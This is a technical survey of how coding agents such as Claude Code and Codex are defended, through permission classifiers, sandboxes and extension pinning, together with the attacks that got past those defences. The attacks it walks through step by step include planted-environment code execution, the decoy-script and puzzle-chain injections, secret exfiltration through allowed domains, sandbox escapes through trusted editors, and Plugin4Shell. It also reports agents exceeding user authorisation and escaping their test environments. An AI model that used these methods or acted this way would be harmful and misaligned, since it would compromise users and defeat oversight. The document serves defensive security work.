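The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool outputs to keep out injected instructions. It also removes the agent's own prose, because a misled agent might argue convincingly for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. Suppose a file tells an agent to send the project's secrets to an outside address for "validation". The classifier doesn't receive that file, but it can still detect that the user never asked for secrets to be sent.

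Anthropic tested other arrangements on its collection of risky actions. Including outputs and prose made the classifier less accurate. When given only the tool calls, the classifier caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly requested. A drawback of the chosen arrangement is that the classifier cannot always tell where a value came from. If an agent cancels job 123, the classifier may have no way to tell whether the agent looked up that number or guessed it.

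Auto mode's decisions therefore depend heavily on what the user says. *Ajar* (2026) used instructions in the system prompt to get Claude Code to propose particular actions, and auto mode blocked some of them. When the same instructions were in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action presented to it. This is reasonable for a tool meant to follow its user, but a developer who pastes in a command from a stranger's instructions may be authorising it without realising. Anthropic has made an exception for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, which the classifier is supposed to block even if the user asks for them. To carry out one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

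OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, but its reviewer has access to more information. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that the reviewer receives the agent's messages as well as its commands and can open relevant files, such as the script behind `npm test`. That could help it catch a planted program, but it also means the reviewer reads text that an attacker may have written, which is the risk Anthropic was trying to avoid.

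### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026. A false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a miss is a dangerous one that it allows.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
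| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode practical, since a gate that wrongly blocked one call in twelve would interrupt almost any long task. But it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. It sometimes treated a phrase like "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history, which the user had not clearly agreed to.

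The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. By the usual statistical estimate, the true rate for similar actions could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from Anthropic's own staff, and most involve an agent going too far with no attacker present.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently that April in *Measuring the Permission Gate* and got much worse results. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but its limits were not, such as which items the agent should clean up or how risky the operation would be. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation.

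Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often achieved the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state, and auto mode doesn't check those edits. Of the actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

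As the researchers say, these figures do not contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose requests that were hard to judge. A person would also disagree with the answer key in some of these cases. The result for file edits matters more than the headline figure, because anyone who can get an agent to make a harmful edit inside the project can avoid auto mode's classifier altogether. Improving the classifier would not prevent this.

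Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. When Apollo retested it, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the examples Anthropic had worked on, although new attacks written against the improved version might succeed more often.

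### No successes in 720 attempts, and attacks that work

The strongest claim for auto mode comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test it against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model. An attack counted as successful if it led to serious harm, such as stolen data or financial fraud. In auto mode, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded.

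The same test suggests that auto mode explains only part of this result. With permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, so it had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review made a clearer difference in Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. These results may not describe the current products, because OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review and the comparison used Trajectory's own browser tools instead of either company's.

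In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger decided to see how the zero would hold up against an attack built for the purpose. On his own blog, wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, he reports getting Claude Code to run his code 60–80% of the time, starting from a request to summarise a website. The Russian security magazine Xakep's *Исследователь обошел защиту Claude Code, попросив ИИ пересказать содержание сайта* (2026) describes the steps:

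1. The agent tries to open the site with its usual tool, and the server returns an error that contains no instructions.
2. The agent decides to use a shell command instead. The server redirects it to an archive file, which it downloads and unpacks.
3. The archive contains encoded documents, an unfamiliar program for decoding them and a Python file called `struct.py`. The agent sensibly refuses to run the program and writes its own decoder.
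4. The decoder uses a standard Python module that loads another standard module called `struct`. Python looks in the current folder first and loads the attacker's file of that name.
5. The file provides the functions the decoder needs, so the decoding works normally. Meanwhile it starts a separate process that downloads and runs the attacker's code.

Rehberger had expected the agent to refuse the unfamiliar program, and the attack relied on that refusal. The agent never obeyed a hostile instruction, but it did download an environment that the attacker had planted. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, first discussed the attack as prompt injection but later agreed with a reader that the environment was the problem.

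This explains why auto mode's defences had so little evidence to act on. The detector that scans tool outputs looks for attempts to hijack the agent, and there were none. The classifier could read the agent's decoder, which was harmless, but not `struct.py`, which arrived inside the archive and was never part of a tool call. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. The classifier may have been unable to identify the process as malicious, because the evidence was in the tool outputs, which it does not receive.

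Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a flaw. According to Xakep, the company said auto mode is a convenience feature for assessing risk and does not guarantee protection against sophisticated injections or attacks assembled from harmless-looking steps. A reader of the announcement of the 720 attempts might expect much stronger protection.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an attack on both auto mode and Codex's Auto-review in July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov hid the attack in an open-source library. It starts when a user asks the agent to check the library for vulnerabilities. The library's README presents a script called `security.sh` as the normal way to run security checks. The script runs some familiar tools and then a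 malicious program, which a decoy source file makes look as if it was built from the library's code.

The exploit worked in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and in Codex with GPT-5.5. The magazine gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliable the attack is. The decoy suggests a limit to the Codex approach. A reviewer that opened the script and then looked for the program's source would find the harmless-looking code that the attacker had planted.

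In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet tested a third route by giving the agent a repository containing a single picture and asking it to write the usual project instructions. A clue in the picture led to a series of puzzles on a website, and one puzzle required the agent to download and run a Python script. In 6 of 10 trials, the agent ran untrusted code and auto mode allowed it.

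The researcher recorded the classifier's verdicts in two of these trials. The classifier gives each action a severity score and blocks anything over 50. In one trial, the agent ran the downloaded script directly inside a weak, home-made sandbox. The classifier flagged the sandbox as inadequate and scored the action 78. In the other, the agent wrote a longer program that answered several puzzles and ran the script along the way, and the classifier scored the same danger only 15. Unlike in Rehberger's attack, the classifier had enough information to block the action in both trials, but it missed the danger when the script was run as part of a larger program. The researcher still called Opus 5 with auto mode the hardest target for prompt injection they had seen.

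The perfect score and the successful attacks can all be accurate. Repeating a scenario ten times helps to show whether an attack works occasionally, but it does not add new kinds of attack, so for that purpose the sample is 72 and not 720. Suppose that attacks work in a share p of all similar scenarios, and work often enough to show up in ten attempts. The chance of finding none among 72 randomly chosen scenarios is (1 − p)⁷². Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest share that the result leaves plausible:

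(1 − p)⁷² = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.1%

The same calculation would give about 0.4% if the test had used 720 different scenarios. But the actual test is compatible with attacks working in up to roughly one in 25 similar scenarios. That would still be a good result for an ordinary user who happens to come across an injection.

But an attacker does not choose scenarios at random. Trajectory's attacks were optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then tried on newer ones, whereas Rehberger designed his for the system he was attacking. The 4% limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, so a new kind of attack could work more often. Rehberger's percentages are also imprecise, because he tested three variants only five times each. Four successes in five runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. Knowing that the attack works repeatedly may be enough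 for a security decision.

### Which attacks a gate can stop

In principle, a gate can stop any model-mediated attack whose harm requires a recognisable action, whether a web page, a tool description or a skill misled the model. ClawGuard's results support this, and this breadth makes permissioning one of the more widely shared defences. Subtle, harmful edits to the project are harder to stop, because auto mode doesn't send them to its classifier and there would be no reason for a simple rule to forbid them.

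When an attacker has planted material in the agent's environment, the approval gate has to determine what a command will run. It could inspect the files involved, but the AI Now exploit used a decoy file, and in 0DIN's attack the hostile commands were in a DNS record that the attacker could change after the check.

An approval system can also let a command run and then judge what it did. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests several approval systems in a harness that can undo the effects of a blocked command, and compares them with auto mode, which runs separately in Claude Code itself. A system that judges commands afterwards can check which files `make test` changed instead of predicting what it will do. YoloFS, a related design, blocks nothing, but after each command it gives the agent a summary of the changes and commands for reversing them. Either approach could have restored the credentials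 that the Makefile deleted. But reversing changes cannot retrieve credentials that a program has already sent to an attacker, so the process would also need restrictions on its network access while it ran.

Direct execution bypasses the gate because the model has not proposed an action. Even a perfect classifier could not have blocked the upload in Datadog's altered Clawsights skill.

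## Sandboxing: limiting what a process can reach

A sandbox limits a program while it runs, so it can restrict code that neither the model nor a permission gate has examined. If `npm test` runs a hostile script, the script can open only the files and network connections that the sandbox allows.

Sandboxing works because an ordinary program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a connection. A sandbox gives the kernel rules for which of these requests to allow. The rules also cover every further process the program starts.

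### Files, processes and network connections

File rules determine which folders a process can read and which it can change. On macOS, Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt, which Apple builds into the operating system. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a simplified version of the policy Codex passes to Seatbelt. This version starts by denying everything, then allows reading anywhere and writing in the project.

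On Linux, both harnesses use bubblewrap, which gives a process its own view of the computer. In Vaughan's example, bubblewrap presents the whole disk as read-only, then places a writable version of the project folder on top. Codex adds seccomp, which restricts the kinds of request a process can make to the kernel. It keeps Landlock, another Linux feature for restricting file access, as a fallback where bubblewrap cannot run properly.

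Process isolation keeps a sandboxed program from getting a program outside the sandbox to act for it. On macOS, applications can control each other through messages called Apple Events. Claude Code's sandbox blocks these by default, because a sandboxed command could otherwise launch an application outside the sandbox. Linux programs often communicate through Unix sockets, which Claude Code's sandbox can block with an optional seccomp filter. The filter matters most on Windows with WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux in a virtual machine. WSL2 uses a Unix socket to start Windows programs, so without the filter, a sandboxed command may be able to start one outside the sandbox.

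Claude Code gives sandboxed commands no direct network access. They can connect only to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic to approved hosts. A tool such as `curl` sends the proxy a hostname, which the proxy checks against the lists of allowed and forbidden domains. A malicious program can't avoid this check by ignoring the proxy, because it has no other way to connect. Most database clients don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to approved hosts.

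File and network limits depend on each other. A process that can read SSH keys and connect anywhere can steal the keys. A process that can write anywhere but has no network access can change a startup file so that a program run later outside the sandbox makes the connection.

### Keeping secrets out of reach

A process cannot steal a password it never receives, and the simplest way to withhold secrets from an agent is to remove them before it starts. In Codex's cloud version, setup scripts can use secrets to install the project's dependencies, but OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent begins work.

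Many tasks need a secret later, for example to fetch issues from GitHub. Claude Code can mask a token in three steps:

1. The harness gives the sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the token.
2. The command sends GitHub a request containing the placeholder.
3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, but only if the request is going to a host the user has permitted.

The proxy has to decrypt the request to make the replacement, so the user must first turn on an experimental setting. Requests to Amazon's cloud service are signed with the secret key, so the proxy also has to sign them again.

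The user also has to say which secrets to protect, because Claude Code has no built-in list. If the user masks a token without naming its hosts, the proxy inserts the real value into requests to every allowed domain.

Masking stops a malicious program in the sandbox from stealing the token but not from misusing it. The program can still send GitHub any request the token permits, and the proxy will authenticate it. A token that can only read issues would limit the damage, because the program could not use it to delete repositories, for example.

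### What an escape would require

Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock restrict a process that still runs on the user's kernel. A container also uses that kernel but usually has its own set of files, so most of the user's files are absent rather than forbidden. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What an escape needs |
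| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel and much of the file system | A kernel flaw, a gap in the rules, or an outside program that acts for the process |
| Container | The kernel and anything the user connects to it | A flaw in the kernel or container software, or a shared folder or socket that gives control of the host |
| MicroVM | Simulated hardware and anything the user connects to it | A flaw in the virtualisation software, or a dangerous shared folder or service |

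NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel because a process that takes control of it must still escape the virtual machine. But the virtualisation software can have flaws. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) describes one in Kata Containers, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. Before version 3.26.0, a malformed or empty container image could cause Kata to attach one of the host's storage devices to the virtual machine.

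One sandbox cannot always run inside another. Bubblewrap often cannot start normally inside a container, so Anthropic offers a weaker mode for that case and advises using it only if the container already provides enough isolation. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* suggests turning off Codex's own sandbox in such a container, but warns that a malicious project could then steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials. The container would still protect the rest of the computer.

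OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, written for developers who build their own agents, recommends isolated machines, such as virtual machines, with separate ones for users or tasks that must not share data. The separation matters because a strong boundary around a single machine does not stop one customer's agent from reading another customer's files on that machine.

### What Claude Code and Codex confine by default

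These are the defaults for shell commands on a local computer:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the sandbox on? | No | Yes |
| Where can sandboxed commands write? | The working folder and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders |
| What can they read? | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Which hosts can they reach? | None without approval | None |
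| Which files in the project stay read-only? | Agent settings, skills, hooks, MCP configuration, editor settings and parts of `.git` | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
| What if the harness cannot enforce the limits? | Commands run without a sandbox | Codex refuses to run the command |

The first and last rows show the most important differences. A Claude Code user has to turn the sandbox on, and has to change another setting to make Claude Code stop when the sandbox is unavailable. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows, whereas Codex does.

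Anthropic and OpenAI both use sandboxing to reduce approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt because the sandbox limits what they can do. Codex also runs routine commands in its sandbox without a prompt and requests approval when a command needs more access, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Users who see fewer prompts are more likely to read them.

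When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may request to run it again outside the sandbox. The user decides in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. But if an existing rule allows the command, it also allows this second attempt. Someone who allowed every `curl` command to avoid repeated prompts may not realise that the rule also lets `curl` run outside the sandbox.

Turning off Claude Code's permission checks also removes much of the sandbox's protection, even if the sandbox is on. Claude Code can then retry a blocked command outside the sandbox without asking the user, and sandboxed commands can reach any host that the user has not explicitly forbidden. Strict settings can prevent both. Codex has separate settings for approval prompts and the sandbox, so a user can turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox in force.

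A downloaded project can also weaken Claude Code's sandbox, because the project's settings file can list commands to run outside it. These commands still go through the permission system, and Claude Code ignores the list if an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. A project can never turn off file isolation completely or direct the proxy to insert a real token.

### NVIDIA's nine controls

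In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published nine controls for coding agents. It considers three of them mandatory.

The first is to block network connections except to trusted destinations. An attacker needs a connection to receive stolen data or to control the machine through a reverse shell. NVIDIA also recommends limiting which DNS servers a process can use, because a program can hide stolen data in the domain names it looks up.

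A second restriction is to block writing outside the project. The shell runs the commands in `~/.zshrc` whenever the user opens a terminal, so a sandboxed process that could edit this file could add code that later runs outside the sandbox. A fake `python` program in `~/.local/bin` could have the same effect the next time the user runs Python. Changing an address in `~/.gitconfig` could send the user's data to the attacker without running any new program.

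The third is to block all changes to the agent's configuration and extensions, including files inside the project. An agent that can edit these files can add a hook or change the command that starts an MCP server. The harness may then run that command outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges. The change can also last beyond the session and spread to everyone who downloads the project. In CVE-2025-53773, a single edit to a settings file turned off Copilot's approval prompts.

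NVIDIA would require users to make such a change manually rather than letting them approve it through the agent. This is inconvenient when someone wants help writing a hook, but people reject approval prompts so rarely that one would be weak protection.

Claude Code's sandbox follows much of this rule. It blocks writes to settings, skills, hooks and MCP configuration inside the project, and users cannot make exceptions for individual files. NVIDIA's ban also covers instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. Codex's list of protected paths does not include AGENTS.md, the file that the malicious Go library wrote in NVIDIA's earlier test. Blocking writes to instruction files would prevent agents from making updates that developers often want, but leaving the files writable lets a compromised session change the instructions that the next session follows.

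The six recommended controls make the remaining attacks harder:

| Recommended control | What it helps prevent |
| --- | --- |
| Block reading outside the project | Searches for secrets and for information about the machine |
| Sandbox the whole editor, including hooks, MCP servers and skills | Extensions that run with the user's full access |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | A kernel flaw that exposes the host |
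| Require approval every time an action crosses the boundary | An old approval that covers a later, hostile action |
| Inject secrets only where the task needs them | Theft of the user's other passwords and tokens |
| Manage how long each sandbox lasts and what it keeps | A growing store of code and secrets from earlier tasks |

Claude Code's usual network prompt falls short of the fourth recommendation. If the user approves a host, sandboxed commands can contact it for the rest of the session, and the user can choose to make the approval permanent. Auto mode is stricter because approval lasts only while a command runs. The agent lists the hosts the command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command.

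### Why the same limits work against many attacks

The kernel enforces a sandbox's limits regardless of why a process tries to access a file. A command might try to delete the user's cloud credentials because the agent followed an injected instruction, ran a planted Makefile or confused two folders. If the credentials are outside the folders the sandbox lets the command change, the deletion fails in all three cases.

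Sandboxing can help even when every step looks innocent. In the Git attack that Wu and colleagues tested, a routine setup command configured Git to run hooks from a folder in the project. Git keeps a project's configuration in `.git/config`, which the Claude Code and Codex sandboxes both protect. If the setup command wrote to that file, it would fail inside either sandbox, although the agent might then ask to run it outside. If someone had already changed the setting, a hook started by a sandboxed commit would still be subject to the sandbox's limits.

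Sandboxing is the most widely shared of the defences, covering injected, planted and mistaken actions. It does not depend on the model resisting hostile text or on a classifier's judgement, but a user or classifier can undo the protection by approving a command that runs outside the sandbox.

Sandboxes often don't cover extensions. Neither harness's command sandbox covers MCP servers, so a malicious server can read a file that the agent's shell commands cannot.

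Running the entire harness inside a sandbox also restricts local hooks and servers, and Anthropic provides a separate sandbox runtime for this. The limits apply even to code that runs before the model makes a choice, such as the command in Datadog's altered Clawsights skill. They do not apply to an MCP server on someone else's computer, whose operator can do anything with the data the agent sends it.

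Putting everything inside one boundary also puts the harness's own credentials alongside the extensions. A malicious hook may be able to steal the key used to pay for the agent's model, even if it can't reach the user's family photos.

### Trusted programs that run the agent's files

In 2026, AI agents under test escaped the environments meant to contain them. Commercial coding tools also had failures that did not require breaking the kernel's rules.

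*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings by the security company Pillar. In most of them, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that a trusted program outside it later used.

One finding was that a sandboxed agent in Cursor could run code outside the sandbox by changing a Python project's interpreter. Python projects often contain a virtual environment, a folder with its own interpreter. The agent could change this interpreter because the folder was inside the project. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, then looked for available interpreters and executed the modified one. This ran the agent's code with the user's privileges, although the agent had made only permitted writes.

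Protecting files by name is difficult. Cursor's sandbox restricted access to `.git`, but Git can keep its data in a folder with a different name. An agent could create such a folder and specify a helper program in its configuration. Cursor's Git extension would later run the helper outside the sandbox.

The vendors' responses varied:

| Finding | Product | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python interpreter changed by the agent | Cursor | Fixed |
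| Git data under another folder name | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Hook configuration written in the project | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Dangerous use of a supposedly safe `git show` command | Codex | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Access to Docker's control socket | Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Listed as fixed, with one advisory |
| Seatbelt rules that allowed anything not forbidden | Antigravity | Google downgraded the report |
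| Editor task written by the agent | Antigravity | Google downgraded the report |

The Docker finding involved a program already running outside the sandbox. Docker starts containers through a background service with broad privileges, which programs control through a Unix socket. An agent that could reach the socket could make the service do things the agent's sandbox would forbid.

It is less clear that every product affected by the Docker problem received a fix. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors issued patches while Google downgraded its two findings. But only three companies make the four products, with Google making both Gemini CLI and Antigravity, so the three vendors would have to include Google.

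Google accepted the Antigravity reports as valid but considered the problems difficult to exploit. For the Seatbelt problem, it reasoned that an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing an injection. That requirement makes an attack harder, but a sandbox for a coding agent should still protect the user in those cases.

Pillar sells a product that monitors what trusted programs do with an agent's files, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem. The fixes and the high-severity bounty for the Codex finding are a more independent sign that the flaws mattered.

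A stronger sandbox around the agent's commands would not have stopped the Python attack. Even if those commands ran in a microVM, an editor running outside it with the same project folder could still execute the modified interpreter. Putting the editor inside the sandbox too would block this route, which is a good reason to follow NVIDIA's recommendation to sandbox the whole editor.

Protecting individual files helps with known cases. Claude Code's list of protected files now includes editor settings and the files that would make a project folder look like a Git data folder. But an agent must be able to edit scripts, tests and build instructions. If the developer later runs `make` in an ordinary terminal, whatever the agent wrote there runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI warns about this in *Permissions*, its guide to Codex's access rules. A cautious developer would therefore run the project's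 code in the same sandbox until someone has reviewed it.

### Tools left outside the boundary

Microsoft (2026) found a different gap in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs the agent automatically when, for example, someone opens an issue on a project. The agent works on a temporary machine that may hold the project's passwords and API keys. Strangers can open issues on a public project and use them to attempt prompt injection.

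Anthropic had partly prepared for this risk: the Action could run shell commands in bubblewrap, with secrets removed from their environment variables. But the built-in Read tool, which opens files, ran inside the main Claude Code process. That process still had its secrets, and on Linux a process can read its own environment variables as if they were a file.

Microsoft tested this in its own project with the shell protections on. Its injection got the model to open that file with the Read tool by presenting the task as a compliance review, and the result contained the Anthropic API key. The injection also had the model remove the recognisable start of the key, so that the model would be less likely to refuse and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets would miss it. Depending on the project's settings, an attacker could then collect the rest of the key from an issue comment, a web request or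 a log.

Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.128 on 5 May. The Read tool now refuses to open several sensitive system files. This stops the attack Microsoft demonstrated, but the tool still runs outside the sandbox.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, the built-in file and web tools follow permission rules, not the sandbox's limits. If a user blocks a folder only in the sandbox settings, the Read tool can still read it. A permission rule that denies reading is safer because it applies to the tool and is also added to the sandbox's rules. Running the whole harness in a container would keep the tool away from other files on the host, but not from a secret that the harness has received. Microsoft's attack took that kind of secret, so it might have worked even in a container.

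### Permitted destinations that carry data out

A network limit can fail when an attacker can use a trusted destination. CVE-2026-54316, published in June 2026, is a flaw in Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which opens web pages. Anthropic had approved Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, so WebFetch could open any page there without asking the user.

An attacker could publish files on Hugging Face, use an injection to make the agent download some of them, and read stolen information from the download counts. For example, the attacker could prepare files for each bit of a password, and the agent would download them only if that bit was one. The requests would look like ordinary downloads, and the agent would not have to upload anything.

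The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. The official record rates its severity as medium (6.0 out of 10), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when the flaw became public. An attacker needed a successful injection before they could use the flaw to get data out.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox would not have limited WebFetch, because that tool runs outside the sandbox. Even a proxy that covers the agent's commands can let data out through an allowed site. If a user allows all of `github.com` so that the agent can download a library, a malicious program may be able to send data to the attacker's account there.

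A proxy that checks only the host's name can also let through connections to sites that aren't approved. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so a program can name an approved host when it opens a connection and then, inside the encrypted request, specify a different site served by the same provider. Anthropic warns that this technique, called domain fronting, may get past the allowlist. A custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic can provide stronger protection, but it then has access to everything the user sends through it.

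Sometimes the check itself is faulty. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) describes an earlier WebFetch flaw in which Claude Code tested only whether an address started with a trusted name. An attacker could register a longer domain with the same beginning, and Claude Code would contact it without asking.

### Harm within the limits

A sandbox cannot prevent an agent from misusing access that its task requires. An agent that manages cloud systems needs to reach the cloud provider and use an account there. If it deletes the wrong database, the sandbox allows the request because it goes to an approved host. The account's permissions have to prevent the deletion. Microsoft recommends giving each token the fewest permissions possible, using a separate key for each automated workflow, and watching for unusual use.

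Logs can also help people find misuse that the sandbox allowed. When a security alert involves Codex, OpenAI uses an AI system to examine the original request, the agent's actions, the approvals and any blocked connections. Its security team then decides whether the agent was doing its job, made a mistake or needs further investigation. This review may limit the damage, but it cannot recover a secret that has already leaked.

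A sandbox also doesn't check whether a permitted edit is good. Microsoft found an attempt to exploit this in a copy of a large open-source documentation project, where an automated agent could search the project, read files and propose changes. Someone opened an issue that appeared to request diagnostic telemetry and gave precise steps for adding code to one page. The agent followed the steps and proposed the change, which contained an invisible image tag designed to steal visitors' login sessions.

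Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which injections worked. If someone had merged the change, the attack would have run outside the agent's sandbox, on the computers of people who visited the documentation. Every tool had worked as intended. NVIDIA explicitly excludes harmful or inaccurate output from its nine controls and considers it the user's responsibility, so people still need to review an agent's code before they merge it.

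## Vetting, pinning and scanning extensions

Extensions often run outside the sandbox that confines an agent's own commands, so the best chance to stop a hostile one may come before it starts. Users and marketplaces can check who published an extension, whether its files have changed, what they contain and what they do in a trial run. An extension can pass any of these checks and still be unsafe.

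### Review and signatures

Red Hat (2026) points out that users consent to a Claude Code plugin only once, when they install it. A skill can then invoke a command, the command can call a script, and the script can contact an MCP server, all without further consent. A reviewer has to follow that whole chain to know what a plugin does.

Few skills get this kind of attention. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that one marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills within months of the format becoming an open standard in late 2025, and that outside contributors had written the vast majority of these skills, which nobody had vetted. A marketplace's approval means that someone examined one version of a skill and found no reason to reject it.

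A digital signature shows where an extension came from. The publisher's software computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the extension's files, and signs it with a private key. The user's software computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, someone who held the private key signed exactly those files. The check does not show what the files do, and the attackers behind ClawHavoc could have signed all their malicious skills.

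Knowing the publisher is still useful, because a marketplace that catches one malicious skill can examine everything else from the same account. Security companies share lists of malicious publishers, skill names and file hashes, and Ji and colleagues used such lists to collect their test material. But a banned attacker can often open another account.

A trustworthy publisher can also lose control of an extension. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by AIR, which sells security for agent extensions, cites takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. Signatures could expose a takeover if the maintainer kept the private key outside the repository and the harness accepted only updates signed with it. But if the repository signs releases automatically, whoever takes it over can sign them too.

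### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

A pin records the exact version that a reviewer approved. In a plugin marketplace, the pin is usually a commit hash, a 40-character identifier that Git computes from a project's files and history, so any change to the files produces a different hash. Red Hat warns that without a pin, a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment, so a single malicious commit reaches everyone who installs it afterwards.

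A pin proves that the code is the same only if the harness checks what it received. AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit without checking that they had got it. It named the flaw Plugin4Shell. Against the first three agents, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker controls the plugin's repository, either as its author or after a takeover.
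2. They create a branch, a named line of development, and give it the pinned hash as its name. They put different code on it and make it the default branch.
3. The harness asks Git to check out the hash. Git finds a branch and a commit that both match, and chooses the branch.
4. The harness installs the attacker's code and reports that it installed the pinned version.

Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's temporary name for whatever it has just fetched. If the repository's default branch was also called `FETCH_HEAD`, Git checked out that branch instead.

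The fix is one line long, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web. After the checkout, the harness compares the commit in the folder with the pinned commit and stops if they differ.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because it can reach plugins that people have already installed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and that the flawed checkout runs again whenever the marketplace changes the pin. Without any action from the user, an attacker could submit a harmless new version for review, create a branch named after its hash, and wait for the marketplace to pin it.

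The branch-name attack also depends on which host stores the plugin's code. GitHub rejects branch names that look like full commit hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. AIR refers to millions of vulnerable agents, but the number with a plugin from a host that allows these names is probably much smaller. A marketplace could protect its users by accepting only plugins stored on GitHub. AIR objects that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not stop the attack on Gemini CLI.

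AIR told all four vendors in June 2026. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared its account with the vendors' own pages in late September:

| Harness | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, with a changelog entry about verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
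| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub responded that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. Their reply is convincing, since GitHub's documentation describes a pinned installation as immune to branch changes. Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, which has no plugin pinning of this kind. Antigravity therefore can't have this flaw, but the lack of pinning doesn't protect its users from a plugin that changes.

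AIR has a commercial interest in the problem, and it says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were safe. The Codex changelog is more independent evidence that a check was missing. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the vendors had published an advisory. An administrator who relies on release notes to decide when to update could easily have kept an old version of Claude Code.

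### Scripts that run during installation

Even a correctly pinned package can run code as soon as someone installs it. npm, for example, lets JavaScript packages supply scripts that run during installation, and some Python packages run their own build code. Users can turn much of this off with npm's `ignore-scripts` setting and an option in pip, Python's installer, to accept only packages that are already built.

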